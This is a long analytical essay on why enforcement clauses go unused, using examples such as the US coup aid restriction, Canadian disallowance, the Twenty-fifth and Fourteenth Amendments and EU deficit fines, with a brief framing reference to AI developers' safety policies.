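# Why written enforcement clauses go unused, and what that means for AI safety policies

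## What an enforcement clause is and how to tell whether it works

An enforcement clause is a written provision that attaches a consequence to a stated breach or condition. Constitutions, treaties, company codes and AI laws contain such clauses, as do AI developers' policies on what they will do if their own models become dangerous. Many of these clauses go unused even after the event they describe has happened, and outsiders often find it hard to tell whether that means the clause has failed.

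One example is a US foreign aid provision from the 1980s, now Section 7008 of the annual appropriations act, which bars direct assistance to the government of a country whose "duly elected head of government" the military has deposed in a coup. In July 2013 the Egyptian army removed Mohamed Morsi, an elected president, suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. About three and a half weeks later the State Department announced that it would not say whether this had been a coup. Its spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, said that the law required no formal determination and that "it is not in our national interest to make such a determination", according to the transcript reprinted in *If You Think You Had a Bad Day on Friday* (Wittes, 2013). The decision let about $1.5 billion in mostly military aid continue, as Reason's *Obama Administration Won't Call Morsi's Removal a 'Coup'* reported.

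### The parts of a clause

The coup clause has several parts, and a weakness in any one of them can leave it unused. The trigger is the condition that permits or requires the consequence. In this clause it has two parts: the military must have overthrown the government or played a decisive role in doing so, and the person removed must have been duly elected, a term the statute leaves undefined. Officials have used both to avoid applying the clause. *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, gives an example of each. When the Honduran military arrested and exiled the president in 2009, the State Department conceded that this was a "coup d'état" but denied that it was a "military coup", partly because the legislature and judiciary had endorsed it. When Niger's president was ousted a year later, the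 department noted that he had extended his rule extrajudicially, which suggested that he no longer counted as duly elected.

The next part is evidence, meaning the facts that show the trigger has been met and the form in which someone must present them. Section 7008 prescribes no form, but this mattered little in Egypt's case because Psaki did not dispute what the army had done.

The enforcer is the person or body that must decide to apply the consequence, and the target is the party that bears it. For the coup clause, the enforcer is in practice the State Department, which also manages relations with the target. The consequence is a cut in aid, though a narrower one than the wording suggests. It generally stops military assistance, but Congress has exempted democracy programmes and much humanitarian, health and counterterrorism money.

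The default rule settles what happens if the deciding body does nothing or cannot agree. Read literally, the ban needs no decision from anyone. In practice, aid continues until the State Department finds that a coup has occurred, and the department has no deadline for considering the question. World trade law shows how much the default matters. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either party to a dispute, including the loser, could veto the adoption of a panel's report. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, reversed the rule, so reports take effect unless every member agrees to reject them (Downs 1998, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*).

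The last part is the power to amend, which Congress holds for the coup clause and has used repeatedly. Starting in fiscal year 2014, it made funds for Egypt available, with conditions, regardless of other provisions of law. In fiscal year 2023, it added a national security waiver, which the State Department first used in 2024 to give Gabon maritime security assistance. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the administration should have asked for such a waiver in 2013, when none existed. It criticized the statute's rigidity but argued that ignoring the statute was worse than changing it.

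### Why disuse is hard to read

Suppose an observer knows only that nobody has ever applied a given clause. Several quite different histories fit that record.

An unused clause may be working. A threat that deters every breach never has to be carried out, which is why Downs calls figures on how rarely punishment occurs "simply indeterminate". Breaches may also have gone undetected, or there may not have been enough proof to act on them. Downs points out that when evidence is poor, retaliating against every apparent violation will punish some that never happened. It can be better to require stronger proof and impose a larger penalty, although politicians who do this can be accused of ignoring violations.

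A third possibility is that parties settle disputes informally. Yang (2006), in *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good*, reports that the convention on trade in endangered species had significant non-compliance over its first thirty years, yet no party had ever taken a dispute to formal adjudication. The parties settled matters among themselves or through the treaty's governing conference. The formal procedure may still influence such settlements. Downs compares them to plea bargaining, where the prospect of a trial shapes the deal, but cautions that the disputes settled quietly may be the least serious ones.

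The remaining possibility is that nobody will apply the clause. Yang's example is Russia under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1995 Russia gave notice that it would miss its January 1, 1996 deadline for ending production. The other parties could have suspended some of its treaty privileges, but instead they recommended international assistance and asked for more reports. In 1998 they decided to keep treating Russia as a party in good standing, even though a committee had found that it was also engaging in prohibited trade. Russia closed its last production facilities at the end of 2000, five years late, which was as long as the grace period it had originally requested.

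A clause is dormant when it remains in force but goes unused even though events have triggered it. Some legal systems recognise a further stage, desuetude, in which long, conscious disuse and public repudiation end a rule's binding force without changing its text. The useful measure for telling a dormant clause from a successful deterrent is use given a breach, meaning the share of triggering episodes in which the enforcer applied the consequence. This measure excludes years without a triggering episode. A clause that deters well will have few episodes to count, while one that nobody will apply may have many, with a rate near zero.

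A rough count for the coup clause shows that the measure is useful but uncertain, mostly because people can disagree about which cases belong in the denominator. The 2025 briefing lists applications after coups in Thailand, Mali, Burma, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2014 and 2023. An earlier edition, from the Congressional Research Service (2023), adds Fiji in 2006, Madagascar in 2009, and Guinea-Bissau and Mali in 2012, for a total of eleven. The executive branch did not invoke the clause in seven other episodes from 2009 to 2021, including Egypt, so the rate of use is eleven out of eighteen, or 61 percent. But in two of those seven, Honduras and Niger in 2010, officials suspended aid without invoking the law so that they could restart programmes at their own discretion. Counting those two as uses raises the rate to 72 percent. If Egypt was the only clear coup among the seven,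 the rate is eleven out of twelve, or 92 percent. The briefing gives the seven only as examples, so the real number of refusals may be higher.

The measure leaves out breaches that nobody discovered. It also leaves out threats that worked, because a prevented breach is not counted as an episode. This second omission biases the rate downward. Targets tend to breach where they already doubt that anyone will respond, so the recorded episodes come disproportionately from situations in which enforcement was least likely. Enforcement clauses can therefore deter a fair number of breaches elsewhere even when the rate is low. A low rate does show, however, that the consequence does not reliably follow the trigger.

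### Two decisions

Whether a clause works depends on two choices, one by the target and one by the enforcer. Let g be what the target gains from a breach, s the size of the sanction, and q the chance that the enforcer applies it. The target breaches if

g > q × s

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that the only relevant criterion is whether the violator would lose at least as much from the punishment as it could gain from the violation, whatever the harm to others. Deterring a government that would save twenty million dollars by ignoring a pollution rule takes a stiffer threat than deterring one that would save two million.

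The enforcer's choice has its own arithmetic. Let F be the value of the future compliance that enforcement would secure, B any direct benefit, such as money recovered, and C the enforcer's own cost. The enforcer acts only if

F + B > C

According to Yang, when one state punishes another, C can include lost trade, lost goodwill and retaliation by the target. F is also a weak reason for any one treaty member to punish. Every member benefits from future compliance, but only the punisher bears C, so each would rather another member did the punishing. In the Egyptian case, F was some deterrence of later coups, B was close to nothing, and C was the risk to relations with a country that Psaki called a "stabilizing pillar of regional peace and security". When a company writes a policy to bind itself, it is both enforcer and target, so C includes the whole sanction.

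The two inequalities are linked, because q is the target's estimate of how likely the second one is to hold. Harsher penalties can therefore fail to deter. Suppose a breach is worth 100 to the target, the sanction is 400 and the chance of enforcement is one in ten. The expected penalty is 40, so the target breaches. If a legislature doubled the sanction to 800 and nothing else changed, the expected penalty would rise to 80, which is still too little. But imposing a larger sanction may also bring the enforcer more litigation or do more damage to its relationship with the target, making it less willing to act. If that halves the chance of enforcement, the expected penalty is still 40.

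| Sanction (s) | Chance of enforcement (q) | Expected penalty (q × s) | Target's choice when g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.10 | 40 | Breach |
| 800 | 0.10 | 80 | Breach |
| 800 | 0.05 | 40 | Breach |
| 200 | 0.60 | 120 | Comply |

In the third row, the expected penalty is back at 40. The last row shows the alternative, a sanction half the original size that the enforcer is willing to apply more often than not. Real targets do not know q precisely, and some fear a small chance of ruin more than the expected penalty implies. The model still helps show which quantities a proposed reform would change.

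### Time inconsistency

An enforcer can benefit from threatening a punishment but lose by carrying it out. Suppose a breach would do the enforcer 200 units of harm, punishing it would do another 50, and the punishment would bring 30 units of benefit through better behaviour later. If the target believes the threat, the enforcer avoids the breach without having to punish anyone. Once a breach has happened, the 200 is lost either way and punishing would leave the enforcer 20 worse off, so it lets the matter drop. A target that can work this out in advance has no reason to believe the threat. Economists call this time inconsistency, and it affects any clause whose consequence someone must choose to apply after the damage has occurred.

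The most drastic remedy in treaty law is Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets parties suspend or terminate a treaty after a material breach. But Simone observes in *Strong States’ Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest* that parties are unlikely to terminate human rights, nuclear non-proliferation or environmental treaties, because doing so would undermine what they had signed the treaty to protect.

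Targets also change their minds over time. Morrison (1994), in *Efficient Breach of International Agreements*, imagines a state that signs a treaty worth $10 billion to it and must later perform an obligation costing $7 billion. If the benefit falls to $5 billion before then, the state will breach unless some punishment makes up the difference. In his other example, a country promises not to seize a copper mine, but after foreign investors open it, the country would rather own the mine than keep its promise.

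A threat can still be credible if the enforcer expects to deal with many more targets. Its F is then larger, because letting one breach pass shows the others what to expect. A reporter raised this problem with Psaki in 2013, suggesting that armies elsewhere might now conclude they could remove an elected president without losing American aid. She answered that every scenario was different.

Some enforcement clauses are weak because their drafters wanted them to be. Downs explains the old GATT's mild penalties this way. Governments generally wanted free trade, but each knew it might need to protect an industry in some future recession, and none could specify the circumstances in advance. They settled on penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough to accept in an emergency, so rare or weak punishment under such a treaty is part of what its members agreed to.

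### Do unused sanctions matter?

The discussion so far has assumed that the target of an enforcement clause weighs what it would gain and lose by breaking the rules. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993), the best-known statement of the managerial school, argues instead that governments rarely break a treaty on purpose. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or the required changes take time. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent binds a government, but the emissions come from power stations and cars, and reducing them takes laws, inspectors and money that the government may not have. The United States accused the Soviet Union of arms control violations every year, and Chayes and Chayes judge all but one of the accusations, over the radar at Krasnoyarsk, to have been open to argument. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and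 of doubtful effect. Their school prefers clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing.

If they are right, little is lost when a sanction goes unused, because raising q or s does not change the behavior of a party that cannot comply or believes it already complies.

The enforcement school, of which Downs is a leading member, accepts that compliance is generally good but disputes the inference that enforcement is therefore unnecessary. Downs and colleagues compare treaties to school orchestras. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose treaties they can keep, and many of these ask for little beyond what the parties would have done anyway. In their model of a tariff agreement, each side starts with tariffs of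 100 percent and punishes cheating by returning to them. A punishment lasting two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even a permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. Downs also reports that among fifty environmental agreements, the more demanding ones tended to have stronger enforcement provisions (a correlation of 0.74), though he calls his measure of depth crude.

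He also distrusts the innocent explanations. Negotiators may leave a term vague because they could not agree, and a party may use the vagueness as an excuse. A party's capacity to comply depends partly on where it chooses to spend money, and if breaking a rule brings financial help, others may worry less about breaking it. One test he suggests is whether the parties are eager to clear up an ambiguity once the problem comes to light, as they should be if it was an accident.

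The evidence does not settle the argument in general, and Chayes and Chayes call a propensity to comply an assumption that nobody can verify. The Russian episode supports either reading. Russia stopped production with help and without sanctions, as a managerialist would hope. But it stopped on the timetable it had asked for, after raising output in 2000 to build a stockpile, and Yang criticizes the managerial approach on those grounds. The disagreement is sharpest for rules that are burdensome to follow and easy to understand, because inability and confusion are the weakest explanations for breaking them. The managerial explanations also cover only the targets of enforcement. They do little to explain the behavior of an enforcer such as the State Department in 2013, which had the facts and spent more than three weeks establishing that it did not have to rule on them.

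## Constitutional powers that fell out of use: Canada and the United States

Canada's federal cabinet can annul any provincial law, but it has not done so since 1943. This power, known as disallowance, comes from the Constitution Act, 1867. A province's lieutenant governor must send each new act to the governor general, and the cabinet, acting in the governor general's name, then has one year to annul it. If the cabinet does nothing, the law stands. The Constitution Act sets almost no condition for using the power, since the cabinet may act whenever it "thinks it fit". According to Dalwood (2024), in *Original Powers*, the Supreme Court of Canada found in 1938 that the power still existed and that only the written procedure limited it.

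Early governments used the power freely. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Disallowance* puts the total at 112 acts, while the Centre for Constitutional Studies, in *Can the Federal Government Disallow Québec's 'Anti-Religious Symbols' Act?*, gives 121. The cabinet annulled 65 acts between 1867 and 1896, or just over two a year, then 31 up to 1920 and 16 up to 1943. It considered some of these laws unconstitutional and called others contrary to federal policy or to "reason, justice and natural equity". Many were from Manitoba and British Columbia, and the Centre for Constitutional Studies traces some of the West's discontent with the federation to the use of this power. The cabinet rarely used it after 1911, apart from a brief revival when the populist Social Credit party won Alberta in 1935. The last act it annulled was an Alberta law against selling land to "enemy aliens" and Hutterites, a communal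 religious group.

Canadian governments stopped annulling provincial laws partly because the courts could decide whether a province had exceeded its powers, and later prime ministers declined to step in when they could. The federal government can also refer a question directly to the Supreme Court, and by 1990, 84 percent of such references had concerned disputes over federalism, as Albert (2019) notes in *Los métodos de la reforma informal*. He adds that Canadians came to see the provinces as equal partners in the federation, so annulling their laws would now lose a federal government votes. Provincial governments do not choose the federal cabinet, but the voters who elected them also vote in federal elections. The cabinet avoids most of the blame by leaving the matter to judges.

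That substitute is weaker against laws that invoke the notwithstanding clause, a 1982 provision that lets a legislature override certain rights in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. In 2019 Quebec passed Bill 21, which bars some public employees from wearing religious symbols, and invoked the clause in advance. In *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, Macfarlane (2026) reads this as an implicit admission that the law violated the Charter. Saskatchewan used the clause in 2023 to require parental consent before schoolchildren changed their names or pronouns, and Alberta announced related restrictions the following year. The Quebec law and the later measures prompted calls for disallowance. Dalwood argued that disallowance was legitimate precisely where a province had blocked the ordinary route through the courts.

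The federal government did not use its power to annul Bill 21. It also made only partial use of the substitute, the courts, because it waited for private groups to challenge the law instead of referring it to the Supreme Court, as CBA National Magazine's *Has cooperative federalism become permissive federalism?* (2026) recounts. In an interview with the magazine, law professor Lawrence David argued that "permissiveness only encourages further encroachment and excesses." On November 27, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada held in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026) that Quebec had validly used its override powers, although one section of Bill 21 infringed democratic rights as it applied to members of the legislature. The one-year period for annulling the law had long expired by then.

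Dalwood proposes that a province's use of the notwithstanding clause to override rights should trigger disallowance. By that standard, Bill 21 and the Saskatchewan law were both breaches, and the federal government disallowed neither. But no federal government has adopted this trigger, and the power is so open-ended that nobody can say how many breaches to count when calculating how often it is used in response.

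### When disuse becomes desuetude

Richard Albert, a constitutional scholar, considers disallowance a dead power. To judge whether a written rule has fallen into desuetude, he considers whether it has been consciously unused for a long time, whether it has been publicly repudiated, whether an unwritten rule has replaced it, whether politicians consider themselves bound by the new rule, and whether lawyers and politicians generally have absorbed the new rule into their understanding of the constitution.

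These criteria are meant to separate desuetude from inactivity. Albert's example of a dormant power is the Australian governor general's authority to dismiss a government or dissolve parliament, which the constitution's designers intended for rare use. A long gap between uses is therefore weak evidence of desuetude by itself. Fotiadou, in *Two must-reads for anyone interested in constitutional change*, adds that people living under young constitutions may judge the passage of time differently from those used to old ones.

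The sense of obligation is the hardest part of the test to apply. Albert follows the British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings in holding that a practice becomes a binding convention only if politicians follow it because they believe they must, not merely because it suits them. Yet one of Albert's reasons for thinking disallowance unusable is that a government would lose votes by using it, which is a matter of convenience. A cabinet would leave the power unused whether it felt bound or feared losing seats in Quebec, so observers have to rely on what politicians say about the power.

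Dalwood has the better argument on that point, at least up to 1982. In 1971, federal and provincial leaders meeting at Victoria negotiated a package of amendments that would have abolished disallowance, but Quebec rejected it. When the provinces later insisted on the notwithstanding clause, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau withdrew his offer to give up the power, according to the political scientist Peter Russell, whom Dalwood quotes. A government that holds a power back in a negotiation has not publicly repudiated it. Dalwood also infers that the power survived as a check on the notwithstanding clause. This inference is less secure, because keeping a power out of a bargain does not show that anyone planned to use it.

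Dalwood also objects to the whole idea of desuetude, holding that a constitutional provision never dies while it remains in the text, because later generations can appeal to it against current practice. Prakash (2020), in *Against Constitution by Convention*, makes the related argument that officials under the US Constitution hold their powers temporarily, as agents of the public, and have no authority to give them away. A president may choose never to veto a bill, but that choice cannot bind the next president. *Constitutional Job Placement*, a post on the Canadian law blog Double Aspect, adds that ideas about a constitution can shift back towards a neglected clause as well as away from it.

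The notwithstanding clause shows that a power that seems dead can come back into use. Albert's 2018 chapter, *The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause*, was subtitled "and How to Revive It". Quebec invoked the clause the next year, and the Supreme Court has now upheld that use. But this revival carried relatively little political risk for Quebec's government, because it was protecting its own law. A federal cabinet that revived disallowance would be annulling a province's law, after more than eighty years in which provinces had learned not to expect it. Even if Dalwood and Prakash are right that the power remains lawful, each year of disuse makes the next use look more like an attack on the provinces, and so makes it riskier for the cabinet.

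### Declaring a president unable to serve

No one has ever used Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which the states ratified in 1967. It covers a president who is unable to do the job and cannot, or will not, admit it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments, currently eight of fifteen, declare in writing to the leaders of both houses of Congress that the president is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office". The vice president immediately becomes acting president.
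2. The president can answer in writing that no inability exists, and takes the powers back unless the vice president and a majority of the department heads object within four days.
3. If they do object, Congress must assemble within 48 hours, unless it is already in session, and has 21 days to decide. The vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of both houses agree that the president is unable to serve. Otherwise the president resumes power.

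Congress may create another body to take the cabinet's place, but the vice president would still have to agree. The final step requires more votes than impeachment, which takes a simple majority in the House and two-thirds only in the Senate.

The amendment doesn't define "unable", but Ronald Reagan fit almost any definition on March 30, 1981, when he was shot and underwent surgery under general anaesthesia. White House lawyers had the Section 4 papers ready, but the vice president and cabinet never signed them. Presidents have been more willing to use Section 3, which lets them hand over power voluntarily. George W. Bush did so twice and Joe Biden once, each time for a few hours during a colonoscopy.

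January 2021 was a harder case for Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment. After Donald Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on January 6, the House voted 223 to 205 on January 12 to urge Vice President Mike Pence to invoke it. Pence had already refused in a letter to the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi. He argued that the amendment dealt with incapacity, and that using it as a punishment would set "a terrible precedent". His reading deserved to be taken seriously, because Trump was conscious and giving orders, and the complaint was about how he had used his powers. Supporters of the resolution replied that a president who would not protect Congress from a mob was failing to perform the duties of the office.

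The two-thirds requirement was probably not what stopped them, because Trump had only eight days left in office. On the usual reading of the text, the vice president keeps the powers while Congress deliberates. Even if Trump had contested the declaration at once, Pence could have remained acting president until the term ended without Congress ever voting. In practice, the decision was up to Pence and eight department heads.

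The vice president and the department heads all had reasons to hold back. The president appoints the department heads and can fire them, even before they sign a declaration. If the attempt fails, they face a president who has returned to power. The president cannot fire the vice president, who is elected, but the two ran on one ticket and share supporters whose votes the vice president will want later. Acting would also give the vice president the president's powers, so even a well-founded declaration looks like a power grab. Betsy DeVos, the education secretary, later said that she had discussed the option with colleagues and that Pence had made clear he would not take it. She and the transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, both resigned over the attack, which let them protest publicly but removed two potential votes for a declaration.

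The House impeached Trump on January 13, with ten Republicans joining the Democrats. The Senate acquitted him a month later, after he had left office, because the 57 to 43 vote to convict fell short of the required two-thirds. Members of Congress also faced pressure from their party and its voters, but Trump could not dismiss them.

Calls to use Section 4 have continued. In June 2024 Chip Roy, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution urging Vice President Kamala Harris to act after Biden's poor performance in a debate. In January 2026 several Democrats called for its use over Trump's messages about acquiring Greenland. Neither vice president acted. By Albert's criteria, Section 4 is dormant but not in desuetude, because politicians of both parties still treat the power as available. But when only the president's opponents ask for it, the president's own party can easily dismiss the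 request as partisan, and everyone who would have to act comes from that party.

### Disqualifying insurrectionists

Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment is a better test of whether an unused power can be revived, because people tried to revive it. Ratified in 1868, it bars from office anyone who swore as a legislator, official or judge to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection or rebellion. Congress can lift the bar by a two-thirds vote of each house. The section was aimed at former Confederates, and in 1870 Congress told federal prosecutors to sue to remove disqualified people from office. Congress lifted the bar for most former Confederates in an 1872 amnesty and for the rest in 1898. In 1919 the House relied on Section 3 when it refused to seat Victor Berger, a socialist convicted over his opposition to the First World War. The section then went essentially unused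 for a century.

The section went unused largely because few officeholders took part in anything resembling a rebellion. Politicians did not repudiate it either, since Congress had granted forgiveness by the method the section itself provides.

In 2022, after the Capitol attack, voters sought to disqualify two members of Congress, Madison Cawthorn and Marjorie Taylor Greene. Cawthorn argued that the 1872 amnesty also covered future insurrections. A federal appeals court rejected that argument, but he had already lost his primary. Georgia officials found the evidence against Greene insufficient. That September, a New Mexico judge enforced the disqualification clause against Couy Griffin, a county commissioner who had joined the crowd at the Capitol, and removed him from office.

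In December 2023 Colorado's supreme court ruled by four votes to three that Trump had engaged in insurrection and could not appear on the state's presidential primary ballot. Maine's secretary of state reached the same conclusion nine days later. The US Supreme Court reversed the Colorado ruling in *Trump v. Anderson* on March 4, 2024, without deciding whether Trump had engaged in insurrection. All nine justices agreed that a state could not disqualify a presidential candidate under Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, partly because states might disagree about the same person. Five also held that enforcing Section 3 against federal candidates and officeholders requires legislation from Congress. The other four said the case did not require that holding, three in a joint opinion and Justice Amy Coney Barrett in her own.

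The decision left Section 3 in force. States can still enforce it against their own officials, and two weeks later the Court declined to hear Griffin's appeal. But the Court found almost no record of states using the section against federal officials after the Civil War, and it counted this against Colorado as a sign that states lacked the power. Even while a clause remains valid, then, an enforcer's failure ever to use it may be treated as evidence that the enforcer never had the power to do so.

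Menendian's *The Shadow Constitution* surveys twelve neglected provisions of the US Constitution. It attributes some of the neglect to politicians' timidity but more of it to courts, which have ignored provisions or read them too narrowly. *Trump v. Anderson* arguably involved both causes. The Court took the power to disqualify federal candidates away from state judges and election officials, whose jobs did not depend on Trump, and left it to Congress, which had repealed its 1870 removal procedure by 1948. A new procedure would have to pass both houses, where members of the candidate's own party sit, and the president, who might be the person it threatened, could veto it.

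## European Union penalties against member states: deficit fines and Article 7

European Union governments have to judge one another. A euro-area state that runs too large a deficit can be fined, but the finance ministers of the other states decide, and any of them may want leniency for their own state a few years later. On November 24, 2026, The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* noted that fines and suspensions of EU funds under the deficit rules had "never yet been imposed on any Member State". The same day, the European Commission, the EU's executive, moved to make Bulgaria the first state to receive such a penalty.

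The rules limit a state's annual deficit to 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Article 126 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the excessive deficit procedure, which leads from a breach to a fine:

1. The Commission writes a report on a state that exceeds the limit or plans to. It can excuse an excess that is small, temporary and exceptional.
2. If the Commission proposes it, the Council, where ministers from the member states vote, declares the deficit excessive and sets a deadline for correcting it.
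3. If the state does too little, the Commission can recommend that the Council find it has taken "no effective action". Since 2011 this finding has been the trigger for a fine on a euro-area state.
4. The Council can then give the state formal notice to take particular measures, and fine it if it still fails to comply.

The Council cannot fine states outside the euro, though it can suspend some of their EU funds.

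### France and Germany in 2003

In 2003 a fine could come only after the fourth step, and every step needed a large majority. That November the Commission recommended that the Council find the French and German efforts inadequate and give both countries formal notice. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case but not on their own. The proposal did not win enough votes. Ministers instead adopted a weaker text that welcomed the two countries' promises to bring their deficits below 3 percent in 2005 and suspended the proceedings, according to Mondaq's *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France* (2004). *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* says the majority "shied away" once it became clear that the sanctions might be used.

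The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice ruled on July 13, 2004. According to the court's summary, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), it refused to hear the complaint that ministers had failed to act against France and Germany, but annulled the text they had adopted instead. Agence Europe's *Court cancels text suspending excessive deficit procedure against Germany and France* (2004) reported that ministers had no right to set the treaty's rules aside and follow an "alternative procedure". Barthelemy's *Court Annuls EU Ministers’ Deficit Decision* (2004) reported that ministers were still free to ignore the Commission's recommendation, though the Commission claimed victory. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels think tank, told VOA that the Council still had "the last word" on fines.

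The Commission then made little use of its win. The day after the ruling, it put off any new recommendation until the autumn, according to *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* (King, 2004). In December it concluded that neither country needed further steps for the time being. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules. Germany missed its target that year, and ministers gave it formal notice only in March 2006, when its deficit was already falling.

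### Reversing the vote

During the euro debt crisis, the EU tried to fix this by changing the default rule, much as the World Trade Organization had done for its panel reports. Regulation 1173/2011 set a fine of 0.2 percent of GDP for states found to have taken no effective action. Once the Commission recommends a fine, it takes effect unless a qualified majority of euro-area ministers rejects it within ten days, a procedure called reverse majority voting. Under today's voting rules, a qualified majority generally means 55 percent of the states, with 65 percent of the population. A few reluctant governments can therefore no longer block a fine by withholding their votes.

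Spain and Portugal were the first to face a deficit fine. On July 12, 2016, ministers found that neither had taken effective action to correct its deficit. The Commission then had 20 days to recommend fines, and the two governments had ten days to ask for a reduction (Council of the EU, 2016). A fine of 0.2 percent of GDP would have been about €2 billion for Spain. Both governments asked for their fines to be reduced to zero. The finding "legally obliged the Commission to propose a fine", according to the European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016), but the rules also let it recommend cancelling the fine after such a request. On July 27, the Commission recommended cancelling both fines, citing the difficult economic environment, the two countries' reforms and their promises to comply.

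Ministers let the recommendation stand and agreed on August 8 not to impose fines and to set new deadlines, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure*. The legal text for Spain, the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2351* (2016), is still titled "on imposing a fine on Spain". The finding also obliged the Commission to propose suspending some of the two countries' EU funds for 2017. EUbusiness reported that the Commission postponed that proposal after talks with the European Parliament. The Commission later dropped it.

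Reverse voting did not help because it starts only once the Commission has made a recommendation, and the Commission could recommend a fine of zero. The new rule even protected that leniency, because any minister who wanted Spain to pay would have needed a qualified majority to change the Commission's text. The reform was designed on the assumption that the Commission would be strict and only the ministers lenient.

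The Commission had reasons to be lenient. Each member state nominates one commissioner, and the Commission needs those governments to pass its laws and agree its budget. Spain had held two inconclusive elections in six months, and Britain had voted to leave the EU in June. The Olive Press' *EU officially lets Spain off the hook for missed deficit targets fine* (2016) reported that governments feared the political fallout of fining countries where anti-austerity feeling was already strong. Others argued that letting Spain and Portugal off would damage the EU's credibility. That harm would be spread over many years and governments, while the Commission would face angry voters there that summer.

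The Commission exercises most of its discretion earlier, and with less attention, when it decides whether a deficit above 3 percent justifies opening a procedure, whether a state deserves more time and whether to call its efforts inadequate. When the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, was asked in May 2016 why France had repeatedly received leeway, he answered "because it is France". In June 2026 five states had exceeded the limit or planned to, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags Bulgaria’s budget deficit as excessive, sharpens fiscal scrutiny*, but the Commission proposed a procedure only for Bulgaria and said it would keep watching Germany, Estonia, Latvia and Slovenia. Agence Europe's *European Commission aims to boost economic competitiveness through European Semester budgetary process* reported that Germany had avoided a procedure the previous autumn because its overrun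 came entirely from military spending, but that Finland had not avoided one.

Some of these distinctions are defensible. The European Commission had invited governments to apply for an escape clause covering defence spending after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and an exemption announced in advance is easier to justify than one found after a breach. But each decision not to proceed stops a case before the reversed vote can affect it. The Commission's own *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites a 2020 review that found reverse voting had increased the Commission's role, but that the Commission "had refrained from proposing financial sanctions".

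### Fines for false statistics

The same 2011 regulation has produced two real fines, both under a provision that lets the Council fine a euro-area state for misreporting its deficit or debt, intentionally or through serious negligence. In July 2015 the Council fined Spain €18.93 million because the region of Valencia had failed to record health spending. In May 2018 it fined Austria €26.82 million over misreported debt in the state of Salzburg. Spain challenged its fine in court and lost.

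Ministers had to approve these fines by an ordinary qualified majority, without the benefit of reverse voting, and they did. Misreporting was easier to penalise than inadequate effort to reduce a deficit because it is a past act that investigators can establish from accounts and correspondence. Judging effort depends on forecasts and on what a government could reasonably have done. Most finance ministers can imagine a recession that pushes their own deficit over 3 percent, but few expect to need leniency for false accounts. Regional administrations had also done the misreporting, so the national government paid without having to admit that its own economic policy had failed.

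The fines were also small, at about 0.002 percent of GDP for Spain and 0.007 percent for Austria. That fits the argument for lower penalties, but two cases are too few to separate the effect of the fines' size from the effect of clear proof.

### Smaller fines and the Bulgarian case

The Commission concluded that the deficit fines were too large to use. In 2022 it proposed lowering them, and the reform that took effect in April 2024 set the fine for ignoring a formal notice at up to 0.05 percent of GDP, accumulating every six months until the state takes effective action, as Parltrack's *Excessive deficit procedure* records. The 2025 proposal would also lower the earlier fine, which Spain and Portugal had escaped, capping it at 0.02 percent of the previous year's GDP, payable every six months, according to the legislative tracker BILL. It would leave the penalties for manipulated statistics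 unchanged.

Bulgaria joined the euro in January 2026, and the Council opened an excessive deficit procedure against it on July 10 (Bonini, 2026, *Bulgaria, il Consiglio UE avvia la procedura per deficit eccessivo*). On November 24 the Commission recommended that ministers find that Bulgaria has not taken effective action, which would expose it to a fine of up to about €23 million. EUalive's *Brussels moves to fine Bulgaria over budget blowout months after euro entry* reports that the Commission forecasts a deficit of 5 percent of GDP for 2026. The Commission also expects net spending, which excludes items such as interest payments, to grow by 10.7 percent against a ceiling of 4.2 percent. Even after an allowance for defence, the overshoot is 2.3 percent of GDP. Finance ministers could decide on the fine at their December 11 meeting or early in 2027.

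Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, accepts the Commission's explanation of why earlier states were not fined. In The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026), he says that the old fines were more than ten times larger and that this is why "it has never come to actual fining". He calls the proposed fine financially "symbolic" but damaging to the country's reputation, and complains that the opposition is eagerly using it.

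The arithmetic supports him on the first point, since two percentage points of deficit above the limit are worth about €2.3 billion to the Bulgarian budget, a hundred times the fine. In the terms used earlier, the reform raises q, the chance of enforcement, by cutting s, the size of the sanction, but it cuts s so far that even a certain fine would cost much less than compliance. Half-yearly fines would take five years to add up to the single payment that Spain and Portugal faced in 2016. Any deterrence must therefore come from embarrassment or the loss of EU funds. If ministers adopt the finding, the Commission must propose suspending some funds, but suspension is not automatic, as the Commission explained in The Sofia Globe's *Proposal to fine Bulgaria has no connection to introduction of the euro* (2026). Radev has said there is no question of that happening.

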